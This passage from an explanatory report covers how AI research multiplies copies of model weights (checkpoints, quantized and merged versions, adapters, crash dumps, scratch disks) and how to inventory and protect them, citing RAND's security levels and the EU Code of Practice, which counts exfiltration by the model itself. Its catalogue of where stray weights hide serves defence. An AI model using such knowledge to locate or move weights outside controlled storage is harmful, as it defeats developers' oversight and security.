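# Copies of AI model weights outside controlled storage: how research multiplies them and how they can be limited

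## What a checkpoint contains and where copies are kept

An AI model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine what the model can do. Anyone who has the weights and knows how the model's layers fit together can run the model on rented hardware, without the developer's filters and logs. Companies that sell access to a model therefore keep its weights on guarded servers, and customers only send text in and get text back.

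Research inside the company tends to multiply copies of the weights. Staff have to load the weights to test a model, find out why it misbehaves, shrink it or train it further, and any of these jobs can leave a copy on a shared disk, an evaluation server or a laptop. Staff mostly make these copies to save time, but a thief who later gets into the network can use any that remain.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 report by the American nonprofit research organization RAND, focuses on protecting weights rather than training data or model designs, partly because weights cost so much to produce. It cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that a thief with the finished weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). RAND also judged weights easier to guard than the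 alternatives, since an engineer can memorize a model's design but not its weights.

### Training state and checkpoints

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the software runs a batch of data through the model, measures the error, and works out how the error would respond to a small change in each weight. That response is the gradient. A separate algorithm, the optimizer, then changes the weights. A common optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight w, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

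m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then updates the weight (leaving aside a correction that matters only early in training) by

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight moves quickly when its gradients keep the same sign and hardly moves when they keep changing sign. The averages take many steps to build up, so a run that restarts without them trains poorly at first. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on cheaper checkpointing, warns that such a restart can cause large spikes or noisy updates.

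A third number to keep for each weight is a 32-bit "master" copy, which the optimizer updates. Most of the computation uses 16-bit numbers because they are faster to process and move, but 16 bits are too coarse for adding up small changes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing.

The weights, the master copy and the two averages make up most of the training state, which is everything a run needs to resume where it stopped. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes the checkpointing system at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, lists the rest: the state of the data-loading software, the random number generator, the step count and the learning-rate schedule.

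A checkpoint is a saved snapshot of a model. Engineers use the word both for the weights alone and for the weights with the training state. With the Adam optimizer, the second kind is about seven times as large as the first.

### Bytes per parameter

*TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes per parameter, with 2 for the 16-bit weight and 4 for each of the three 32-bit values. The sizes for a model with a trillion parameters are as follows.

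| What the file holds | Bytes per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 | 2 TB |
| Weights at 8 bits | 1 | 1 TB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 | 0.5 TB |
| Training checkpoint (16-bit weights and three 32-bit values) | 2 + 3 × 4 = 14 | 14 TB |

The 8-bit and 4-bit sizes are what quantization yields: it stores each weight in fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy.

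Real files are close to these figures, with some variation. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). MLCommons, an industry body that runs benchmarks, puts a training checkpoint at 15 TB for a trillion-parameter model that it extrapolated from the smaller Llama 3 family. Optimizer state makes up 13.2 TB of that. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI save only the three 32-bit values for each parameter, because their software rebuilds the 16-bit weights on loading (2026, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*). At 12 bytes per parameter, their checkpoint for a model of 166.7 billion parameters takes up 1,863 GiB, or about 2 TB.

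Checkpoint size also depends on the optimizer. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps one running average where Adam keeps two. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) used Muon for most of a Qwen model. Its checkpoints for resuming training were 923 GB, roughly four times the size of the 16-bit weights it saved for serving and evaluation (about 225 GB). Fourteen bytes is therefore a fair figure for Adam but does not apply to every optimizer.

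The extra terabytes in a full training checkpoint hardly matter for secrecy, because every such checkpoint contains the model. Even checkpoints that omit the 16-bit weights contain it, since the master copy stores the same weights at higher precision. Someone who only wants to run the model can keep 2 TB of a 14 TB checkpoint and delete the rest.

### Why training saves again and again

In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync and share one set of weights, so if one machine fails, the whole cluster stalls. Anything held only in the failed machine's memory is lost. Han and colleagues cite Meta's record of 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, during 54 days of training Llama 3.

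MLCommons's rule of thumb is that a failure should erase no more than 5% of the progress made since the previous failure, which means saving about 20 checkpoints between one expected failure and the next. MLCommons applied this rule to Meta's cluster of 16,000 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), which failed nearly eight times a day, and arrived at about 155 checkpoints a day, or one every 9.3 minutes. Failures rise roughly in proportion to the number of chips, so a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need 967 checkpoints a day. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would write more than 14 petabytes daily for failure recovery alone.

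Those are targets from a model of failure rates, and in practice developers seem to save less often. *BitSnap* (2025), a paper on compressing checkpoints, reports that researchers typically save every few hundred steps, partly because saving slows the run. *Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes a family of models for robotics and other physical tasks, reports using a 30-minute interval to compare ways of saving. *Optimizing checkpoint bandwidth for LLM training*, by the storage company VAST Data, reports 85,000 checkpoints across 40 large runs, an average of a little over 2,100 per run. VAST has a commercial interest in large numbers, but the order of magnitude is believable, because a run that saved every half hour would reach that average in about six weeks.

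A training run writes far more checkpoints than are kept. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, recommends a setting that keeps only two. Wan and colleagues recommend keeping more for serious runs, arguing that hardware faults and software bugs are inevitable and that checkpoints from different points in the run protect against them. Evaluation and later stages of training also use intermediate checkpoints. A finished run can therefore leave behind a series of earlier versions of the model, and the last few are presumably almost as capable as the final one.

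### Where the files go

Where copies are kept depends largely on write speed. *What Broke & Why* reports a measured speed of roughly 50 MB per second for network storage, so a 152 GB model takes about 50 minutes to save there. In one run, a training step that normally took 735 seconds took 965 when it coincided with a save. The guide recommends writing first to a fast disk inside the machine, then copying the files to network storage in the background. Yao and He also save their full checkpoints to the training machine's local disk.

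Other systems spread the data further. Han and colleagues built one that keeps recent changes in the machine's own memory and in a neighbouring machine's memory, and moves complete checkpoints to remote storage less often. It clears old data from memory only once the corresponding remote checkpoint is safe. Wan and colleagues report that users at ByteDance choose where to store checkpoints, with local disks for debugging and large shared file systems for formal training runs. The same weights may therefore be in two or three places by design, before any careless copying.

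Whether that is a problem depends on whether each of those places is a controlled store, meaning a storage system for weights that restricts, logs and monitors access. One example is a cloud storage folder that only a few named accounts can open and that logs every read and sends alerts for unusual ones. A shared file system that every researcher can browse freely does not qualify, whatever hardware it runs on.

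Scratch storage is fast disk space, shared or local, for temporary working files. A typical example is the drive inside a training machine where each checkpoint is written before it is copied over the network. Because nobody plans to leave files there for long, there may be no logging or deletion date.

An unmanaged copy is a copy of weights, or of a file made from them, that lies outside every controlled store. *What Broke & Why* describes how one can arise by accident. Engineers usually run training software in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own temporary file system. A path inside the container can appear to lead to the shared network volume but actually lead to the container's local disk. If an engineer downloads a 152 GB model to such a path, the download succeeds, but the next container cannot access the file. The guide treats this as a threat to correctness, because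 a later run may pick up the stale copy and train the wrong checkpoint. The leftover copy is also a security problem, because the disk may hold a full set of weights that nobody thinks to look for until someone clears it.

An unmanaged copy remains unmanaged even if a manager approves it. For example, if a researcher gets permission to put a checkpoint on an evaluation server that has no access log, that copy is still unmanaged.

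### RAND's security levels and the weakest copy

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND interviewed 32 experts (the concluding chapter gives the number as 31). Fourteen were senior staff of leading AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government specialists in information security, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organizations, and two specialists in insider threats. RAND also searched the literature and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each one was for five grades of attacker, and matched a level of protection to each grade.

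Each of the resulting security levels, SL1 to SL5, is defined by the attacker a system should be able to stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research ideas, reprints the resources that go with each level.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
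| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer means but existing access |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
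| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion, with state resources |

The 2026 report calls these levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a parallel scale for ideas, but this section keeps the older names. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop its attacker, or most of that attacker's attempts. One could only "plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024. The levels rest on expert judgment, not trials. RAND reports that its experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require and disagreed more at each higher level.

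One of the 38 routes to the weights is an additional, less secure copy. RAND mentions backups, local copies used by research teams, checkpoints left over from training, and copies that researchers meant to be temporary. It argues that these matter because the routes work independently, so a company that defends its main store well can still lose the model through a poorly defended copy.

Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a 1% chance per year of getting the weights from the main store and, independently, a 20% chance of getting them from a forgotten copy on a desktop machine. The chance that the weights are stolen in a given year is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.80, or 20.8%. Halving the risk at the main store, perhaps at great expense, lowers this to 20.4%. Deleting the forgotten copy instead lowers it to 1%. In RAND's terms, a model behind SL4 defences with a usable copy on an SL1 machine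 has roughly SL1 protection.

The logic seems hard to dispute, but it is less clear how often it applies in practice. RAND's evidence for this route includes a stolen laptop with personal data on 17.5 million American veterans and service members, user databases that Uber had backed up to a less secure system, and a USB stick with Heathrow Airport's security plans that an employee dropped in the street. None of these cases involves model weights. They show that organizations lose sensitive data through stray copies, but not how many stray copies an AI company has or how easily an intruder would find one.

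All of this concerns unreleased models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, RAND sees no value in securing individual copies, since anyone can download another. Many of the file sizes and working habits described above come from people who train or study public models. They are evidence about closed companies only to the extent that those companies save and store their checkpoints in similar ways.

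## What counts as a copy of a model

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six language models whose developers published almost everything they made while building them. The release includes 380 checkpoints, 23 quantized builds and some adapters (small files of extra weights that change how a model behaves). If a company kept such files secret, a security team searching only for exact duplicates of the six final models would miss nearly all of the files.

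One test of whether a file is a copy is whether its bits are the same as the original's. Software can check this by comparing the two files' hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any bit changes. The check is quick and needs no judgment. Another test is whether a model run from the file does the same tasks about as well as the original. Measuring that takes time, and somebody has to decide how close is close enough. The last test is whether someone could recover the original weights from the file, at least approximately, perhaps with the help of other files they are likely to have.

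The tests often give different answers. An encrypted backup has different bits from the original and cannot run, but anyone with the key can recover every weight. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek converts some weights from a 4-bit to an 8-bit format without changing their values, so the model stays the same although its bits differ. A model trained to imitate another may behave much like it but contain none of its weights.

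Here is how eight kinds of file compare with the finished model from which, or on the way to which, a developer made them.

| File | Same bits? | About the same abilities? | Finished weights recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shard of a checkpoint | Yes, for its part | No | Only that part |
| Early training checkpoint | No | Depends how early | Not without more training |
| Version without safety training | No | Yes, minus the refusals | Not without more training |
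| 4-bit version | No | Nearly | Approximately |
| Adapter alone | No | No | No |
| Adapter merged into the model | No | Yes, as modified | Sometimes |
| Part of a mixture-of-experts model | Yes, for its part | Unclear | Only that part |
| Distilled model | No | Sometimes | No |

### Fragments and earlier versions

Developers split a large checkpoint across many files, called shards. Someone who finds one shard out of a hundred has an exact copy of about 1% of the weights but cannot run the model with it. RAND doubted that such a small share needs protecting, though it warned that this judgment might change. But if a carelessly written job leaves a different shard on each of a hundred machines, an intruder who can reach all of them can assemble the full model, even though no single machine holds it.

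It is harder to judge whether part of a mixture-of-experts model counts as a copy. Most layers of such a model contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The largest K2-Horizon model uses 8 of 192 experts per layer. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* uses 16 of 896, so only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7%, are used for any one token. A thief could not take just that 3.7%, because the router picks different experts for the next token. A thief with a random quarter of K2-Horizon's experts would have, on average, only two of the eight that the router picks in each layer.

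RAND suggested that 25% of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It offered the figure as an example, not based on any measurement, and whether 25% is enough surely depends on which part the thief gets. Until someone measures this, it seems prudent to treat a large part of a mixture-of-experts model as a degraded copy.

How closely an early checkpoint resembles the finished model depends on how far into training it was saved. One from the first days is probably close to worthless. One from the end of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, already reflects most of the expense of training. Pre-training took most of the computing power for K2-Horizon, while the final stage, which improved the largest model at particular kinds of work, took 13.3 days. A thief with a checkpoint from the end of pre-training would still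 have to do something like that final stage.

Checkpoints can also be worth more together than separately. For five of the six models, the K2 Team averaged the last few pre-training checkpoints and continued from the average, which anyone who has those checkpoints can also compute.

To be useful for security, a definition of "copy" must include versions of the model without safety training. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, so the version saved just before that has much the same knowledge but is less likely to refuse. Its hash and its answers to dangerous questions differ from the finished model's, but it is more useful to someone who wants those answers.

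### How quantization works

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a few permitted values. Four bits can encode only 16 patterns, which in the usual 4-bit floating-point layout stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Most real weights are far smaller than the nonzero values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own scale. For example, a block might include the weights 0.12, 0.094, −0.045 and 0.031, with 0.12 as its largest.

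1. The software chooses a scale that turns the largest weight into 6, the largest permitted value. Here the scale is 0.12 / 6 = 0.02.
2. It divides every weight by the scale, which gives 6, 4.7, −2.25 and 1.55.
3. It rounds each result to the nearest permitted value: 6, 4, −2 and 1.5.
4. It stores these as 4-bit codes and stores the scale once for the whole block.

To run the model, the software multiplies the codes by the scale and gets 0.12, 0.08, −0.04 and 0.03. The second weight has shrunk by 15% because there is no permitted value between 4 and 6. *Four Over Six* (2025) proposes scaling some blocks so that the largest weight becomes 4. Here the scale becomes 0.03 and the weights come back as 0.12, 0.09, −0.045 and 0.03, much closer to the originals.

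The scales also take up a little space. Two formats dominate the recent literature, and *QATFactory* (2026) gives their sizes. MXFP4 shares one 8-bit scale among 32 weights, so it needs 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4, from the chip maker Nvidia, shares one among 16 and needs 4.5 bits. MXFP4 also restricts the scale to powers of two, so in the example it would have to use 1/64 or 1/32 instead of 0.02. This restriction makes it harder to preserve the model's quality.

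A developer can round the weights after training or prepare the model for rounding during training. In the second approach, called quantization-aware training, the model computes with rounded weights while the optimizer updates an unrounded master copy, so training tends to settle on weights that still work after rounding. DeepSeek used this approach in the later stages of training DeepSeek-V4.

Many different sets of 16-bit weights round to the same 4-bit file, so nobody can recover the exact original from it. Someone with the file can still recover an approximation that is good enough for most purposes.

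### What 4-bit versions lose

Quantizing the largest K2-Horizon model to 4 bits shrank it from 706 to 214 GiB and lowered its scores by about 0.6 points on average over seven benchmarks. The K2 Team quantized only the experts, which hold 97% of the parameters. Small models lost more in another 4-bit format, where those with 3.7 and 0.9 billion parameters dropped 6.9 and 5.3 points, while those with 32 and 36 billion had no measurable loss. This is bad for security because the models most worth stealing can be compressed with the least loss.

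Other measurements gave broadly similar results. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares 4-bit and 8-bit versions of a large South Korean model on eleven tasks. The 4-bit version kept 99.0% of the average score, though it lost about 2.5 points on each of two mathematics tests. It needed at least 370 GB of memory to run, compared with 646 GB for the 8-bit version. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) summarizes more than 500,000 evaluations that Kurtic and colleagues ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Models with 4-bit weights performed comparably to 8-bit ones in many settings. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter model shrank from 140 GB to 35 GB, small enough for a single GPU.

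Even the small losses may overstate the damage to the stored weights. A model also computes temporary numbers, called activations, as it runs, and some 4-bit formats round those too. With 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations, K2-Horizon's largest model lost 0.74 points on the mean of three benchmarks. With the same weights, it lost 0.07 points with 8-bit activations and gained 0.75 with 16-bit activations. These were single runs, so the gain is presumably noise, but the K2 Team concluded that the loss came from the activations. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) reports a similar result for a small Llama model, whose 4-bit weights matched or beat the 16-bit baseline on three tasks when the activations had 6 bits. Someone who takes a 4-bit file can choose to run it with higher-precision activations.

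The rounding method matters, however. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) found that plain MXFP4 trailed NVFP4 by about 10% on average and that better scaling cut the gap to under 1%. A carelessly rounded 4-bit version can therefore be noticeably worse than a carefully rounded one of about the same size. The K2 Team points out that its benchmark tests used short texts and do not establish how well the compressed models handle very long ones.

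Developers release the weights of a growing number of models at about 4 bits, so there is no better released version to compare a copy with. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), a survey, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek's 4-bit release. All three store most of their experts' weights in 4 bits and keep more sensitive parts, such as the attention layers, at higher precision. Kimi K3 followed in 2026, and *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) adds GPT-OSS-20B, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A duplicate of any of these files passes all three tests, although the developer may still have the master copy from training.

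Even then, someone can easily change a copy's hash without meaning to disguise it. *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a version of Kimi K3 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, converts the experts from MXFP4 to a different 4-bit format so that they run on particular software. The conversion covers 247,296 of the model's 249,694 weight tensors (blocks of numbers). Hardly any of the stored data would match the original, but it is clearly still the same model.

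Researchers already treat a 4-bit copy of a model as the model itself. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a study of hidden computation in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, used 4-bit copies because the full versions did not fit in the available GPU memory, and it presented the results as findings about those models. A 4-bit copy close enough to the original for this research is also close enough to be worth stealing, so it should count as a copy of the model.

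### Adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights and produces another full-size file. A low-rank adapter is a cheaper alternative. The developer freezes a weight matrix W, which has n rows and m columns, and trains two thin matrices: U, with n rows and r columns, and D, with r rows and m columns. The model then computes with

W + (α / r) · U · D

where α is a fixed multiplier and r, the rank, is a small number. Together U and D contain r × (n + m) numbers.

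An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67.1 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 16 × 16,384 = 262,144 numbers, or 0.39% as many. A model with 320 such matrices, for example four in each of 80 layers, would need about 84 million adapter numbers. At 16 bits per number, the adapters take up 168 MB and the matrices take up 43 GB.

The need to guard an adapter depends mostly on whether its base, the model the developer trained it for, is secret. If the base is secret, someone who finds the adapter on a laptop cannot generate text with it alone, because it contains only changes to weights that the finder does not have. But it does reveal parts of the base's design, including the dimensions of its matrices and often the number of layers. A thief who takes the adapter now could also use it if the base leaks later. Restricting access to the adapter and recording where it is stored therefore seem reasonable.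 Treating it like the base weights would be much less convenient and add little protection.

Once the base has leaked, the adapter may be the only part of the product that is still secret, and at 168 MB it is far easier to steal than terabytes of weights. If the adapter only makes a chatbot more polite, the base leak has already done most of the harm. But leaking an adapter that teaches the model a dangerous skill or removes its refusals could do much more harm, so such an adapter deserves the protection that the base was supposed to have.

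RAND's argument that copies of public models are not worth securing does not cover a private adapter for a public model, because the public has only the base. The adapter may be the only secret of a company that builds on an open model. Its value depends on how easily others could make their own. The K2 Team trained rank-128 adapters that speed up its 7-billion-parameter model. The training took about 60 hours on 64 GPUs, which many companies could afford. Most adapters for public models are therefore ordinary trade secrets. The exceptions are those trained on rare or hazardous data that outsiders could not easily replace.

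### Merged and distilled models

A developer can also merge an adapter into its base by doing the addition above once and saving the result. The new file is as large as the base and runs without the adapter. Nearly every number in the affected matrices has changed slightly, so the file's hash can't be used to trace it to the base. Anyone who also has the adapter can subtract it to recover the base, apart from rounding errors. Published research has shown that merged derivatives can reveal the weights of their base. A merged model therefore needs the same protection as the base, however minor the fine-tuning was.

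Developers also merge full-size models. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model, for fields such as search and scientific reasoning, and combined their weights into one model. The merge took a few minutes and kept most of what each specialist had learned. Each specialist is a complete, capable model, but it is easy to forget after a successful merge because it is no longer needed.

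Distillation transfers abilities without transferring weights. A "student" model learns to give the same probabilities to possible next tokens as a "teacher" does. For DeepSeek-V4, the student wrote text, the teachers computed their own probabilities for each next token, and training reduced

L = Σ wᵢ · D(student ‖ teacherᵢ)

where D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and wᵢ is the importance given to teacher i. D is zero when student and teacher agree completely. DeepSeek used more than ten teachers, each a specialist in some field, and kept their weights in central storage from which the training software loaded them as needed.

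The student's file does not contain the teachers' weights, so it passes neither the bit test nor the recovery test. The student's abilities may be close to the teachers' or far below them, depending on its size and training. It makes more sense to treat the student as a new model and protect it according to what it can do. This does not apply to the teachers, because each is a full derivative of the developer's own model.

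### RAND's scope and the European Code of Practice

RAND's analysis covers the theft, copying or mimicry of a frontier model's weights. Mimicry includes distillation by outsiders, who send a model many queries and train a student model on the replies. RAND counts this as an attack because it can produce a functional equivalent of the weights without any file leaving the company.

The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI defines the model more broadly and theft more narrowly. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. According to the glossary, one model may have many versions, including some fine-tuned for different purposes or given different tools or safeguards. For assessing and reducing risk, "model" means all the versions that together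 create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, equally advanced ones with few or no safeguards, and widely used ones. The definition therefore covers a version without safety training.

The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as access to, or transfer of, "weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorized party. It does not define "associated assets", but an adapter is a plausible example. Distillation by outsiders does not seem to count as exfiltration under this definition because it takes nothing out of storage, although it is within RAND's scope.

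Signatories to the Code promise to protect a model until they publish or securely delete its weights, but a model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anybody can download. For this comparison, the Code narrows its definition of "model" again, to a single version. The developer of a powerful model could therefore leave a much weaker distilled student unprotected, which is sensible. A 4-bit version that scores half a point lower than its parent would rarely be exempt, unless the parent was already close in capability to a downloadable model.

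The deletion condition is harder to meet than it looks. If fine-tuned and unsafeguarded versions all count as the same model, then on a natural reading the developer has not deleted the model while any of them remains on a scratch disk.

### What an inventory should count

An inventory should list every file from which someone could run the model or a close relative of it. That covers late checkpoints, versions without safety training, quantized and requantized versions, merged models, and the specialist models used to make them. Each entry should name the parent model and the format, because a derivative can't be matched to its parent by hash.

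Each fragment needs an entry that records which model it comes from and what share of the weights it holds, so that the security team can add up how much of a model a given person or intruder could reach. A shard holding 1% of the weights may need no special protection on its own, but the combined fragments do.

Each adapter should have its own entry, with the name of its base model and whether that base is secret, leaked or public. If a base model leaks, the team can find within minutes which adapters have become more valuable as a result. A distilled model should be listed as a new model, with its own assessment and a link to its teacher models.

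A list like this could run to hundreds of entries for a handful of models, and people stop maintaining lists that are too long. The team can leave off unmodified copies of public models. For the rest, it can use a cut-off based on the Code's exemption and stop tracking a file once that file, combined with whatever else an intruder could plausibly get, gives them less than they could download for free. That would remove the earliest checkpoints and the weakest student models, and more files as public models improve.

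## How debugging, evaluation, quantization and local experiments create copies

Software probably makes most of the copies in a research organization. A job set to save its state every half hour keeps doing so until someone changes the setting. People make far fewer copies on purpose, usually to avoid waiting, but those are more likely to end up on a disk that nobody monitors.

### Resharding

A large model does not fit on one GPU, so training software splits each weight matrix among many GPUs, and each GPU saves its own part of the checkpoint. These files don't fit a job that uses a different number of GPUs. For example, if four GPUs trained a matrix with eight rows, the checkpoint has four files of two rows each, but a job with two GPUs needs four rows on each. Rearranging the files to fit is called resharding.

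Wan and colleagues counted how often jobs on ByteDance's AI platform needed this over six months.

| Reason for resharding | Times in six months | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming a training run | 1,870 | 5.4% |
| Moving a model to the next training stage | 13,080 | 37.6% |
| Evaluating a model | 19,844 | 57.0% |
| Total | 34,794 | 100% |

That is about 190 a day. A training run may resume on fewer GPUs because some machines broke, or on more because another job finished. Later stages of training use less data and so need fewer GPUs. Evaluation runs on separate machines, often with only a handful of GPUs.

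ByteDance's engineers used to write a separate script for each case in which a checkpoint had to be rearranged for a different layout of GPUs. The script ran as its own job, which downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded the result as a new checkpoint while the job that needed it waited. This took 31 minutes on average to resume training, and 10 or 11 minutes for other purposes. The longest script had 3,193 lines. Each new checkpoint suited only one GPU layout, so other jobs could not freely reuse it, and Wan and colleagues mention the extra storage as one of the drawbacks. Each run therefore added a second complete set of weights to storage, and presumably put another on the machine that did the rearranging, at least for a while.

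The company's newer system, ByteCheckpoint, reshards while it loads, so it never writes a second checkpoint. Along with the checkpoint it saves an index, which records where each piece belongs in the full matrix and the file and byte where it starts. In the example above, the first of the two GPUs needs rows 1 to 4. The software uses the index to find them in the first two files and reads only those. The pieces pass through a folder held in memory, so a restart erases them.

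ByteDance made this change to save engineering time and GPU hours. The change also leaves fewer copies of the weights, which seems to have been a side effect. This is encouraging because nobody had to give up convenience for it.

The total of 34,794 is a count of operations, not files. Jobs may have resharded the same checkpoint dozens of times, and ByteDance may have deleted many of the rearranged versions within hours. The platform also trains image and video models, some of them small, such as the 4-billion-parameter video model in the paper's tests. The figure is still a useful measure of how often ordinary work at a large developer gives someone a reason to copy weights, and evaluation is the most common reason.

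### Evaluation

Shanghai AI Laboratory found something similar when it studied its own jobs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) covers two of the laboratory's clusters from March to August 2023. In one of them, evaluation made up 92.9% of GPU jobs but used 0.8% of GPU time, while pre-training made up 3.2% of jobs and used 94.0% of the time. That cluster ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in those six months, so it averaged roughly 100 evaluation jobs a day.

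The numbers are high because the laboratory evaluates every checkpoint during pre-training on about 60 sets of test questions. In the simplest arrangement, each test set is a separate job that loads the model from remote storage. Loading leaves no file behind, since the weights disappear from memory when the job ends, but it is slow. In one of the clusters, each machine had a 25-gigabit-per-second connection to storage, which all its jobs shared. A trillion-parameter model at 16 bits would take about 11 minutes to load over that connection even with no other traffic. Anyone who runs several tests a day on such a model has a good reason to keep a copy on the machine's own disk.

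The laboratory solved this with a coordinating program that first sends each machine one job to load the model into shared memory. The test jobs read the model from there, and the coordinator clears the files when the evaluation ends. In a trial with a 7-billion-parameter model and 63 test sets, evaluation ran 1.3 times as fast on one machine and 1.8 times as fast on four.

This creates one short-lived copy per machine, which seems about as good as one can expect, provided the copy is always cleared. In the cluster with the many evaluation jobs, 6.7% of evaluation tasks had errors. A cleanup step that runs only after a successful evaluation would therefore regularly leave copies behind. Those in shared memory would disappear when the machine restarts, but those on a local disk would stay.

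Evaluation also adds files to central storage. Most tests need only the weights, so teams often export them separately from the training state, as Yao and He did. A team that exports every checkpoint it evaluates doubles the number of files that contain the model.

The original checkpoints also remain in storage. At ByteDance, evaluation jobs usually download a new checkpoint soon after training saves it. After that, hardly anyone opens it unless the training run had problems. Wan and colleagues nevertheless say that the company must preserve all checkpoint files so that people can later trace how a model was produced. These files may be well guarded, but there are a great many of them. The system moves older checkpoints from fast drives to cheaper hard disks but keeps their old addresses working, so a script that could open a checkpoint before the move can still open it afterwards.

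### Debugging and crashes

Sometimes a model's error jumps in the middle of training and does not come back down. Shanghai AI Laboratory's software responds by returning to a checkpoint from before the jump and skipping the next batches of data. To find the cause, an engineer can load the checkpoints from before and after the jump, rerun the steps in between with extra logging, then change something and run them again.

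People keep many old checkpoints because they can't predict which one they will need for debugging. *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns* (2025) includes debugging among the reasons to save checkpoints, as well as studying how a model develops and pausing a job so that a more urgent one can use the machines.

Storage systems make it easy to keep checkpoints. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the team training the Apertus model on the Swiss supercomputer Alps wrote a checkpoint every 250 steps to high-capacity hard disks and reserved the faster drives for training data. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) recommends a similar arrangement for shared supercomputers, where checkpoints can take up terabytes across thousands of files and users need them for some time. This is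 sensible engineering, but it puts checkpoints on the disks with the most room, where users have the least need to delete old files.

Engineers often debug on local disks, as at ByteDance, and the access rules and logs of central storage do not cover those disks. Once the bug is fixed, the engineer no longer needs the files but has no particular reason to delete them. Debugging probably creates far fewer copies than evaluation. Shanghai AI Laboratory analysed the logs of 32,500 tasks in one cluster, and only about 550 of them (1.7%) were for debugging. But copies made for debugging are more likely to be unmanaged.

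Failures can also create files automatically. OpenGPT-X was a publicly funded German project that trained language models for European languages on shared supercomputers. *Training LLMs on HPC Systems* (Penke, John and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project changed its job scripts to save a checkpoint immediately whenever the scheduling software ran into an error. This protects the training run but adds unplanned checkpoints to the regular ones.

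A crash during a save can also leave a partial copy of the weights on disk. Training software often writes a checkpoint under a temporary name and renames it only when the file is complete, so that no later job loads half a checkpoint. *Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench* (2026) found about 100,000 temporary files that lasted only milliseconds, many of them from this kind of saving. If the machine fails before the renaming, the unfinished file may stay on the disk under a name that nobody would think to look for. It may hold anything from a small fraction of the weights to nearly all of them.

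Crash dumps are harder to assess, because there seem to be no published figures on how often they contain weights. When a program crashes, the operating system can save the contents of its memory to disk so that engineers can find out what went wrong. The dump may include the weights if they were in the machine's main memory at the time, which is quite possible on training machines. Shanghai AI Laboratory's servers, for example, have 1 or 2 TB of main memory, and the laboratory uses it to hold checkpoints that are waiting to go to remote storage. A dump from one machine in a large training run would usually contain only that machine's share of the model, but a dump from a machine testing a small model could contain all of it. Getting usable weights out of a dump also takes some skill, so this is a possibility to check rather than a known problem.

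### Conversion, quantization and fine-tuning

Training programs often save checkpoints in a different format from the one needed to run the finished model. Engineers then use a conversion tool, which writes a second copy of the weights and normally leaves the original in place. They keep the original in case the conversion is faulty, and they keep the converted version because the next person will need it.

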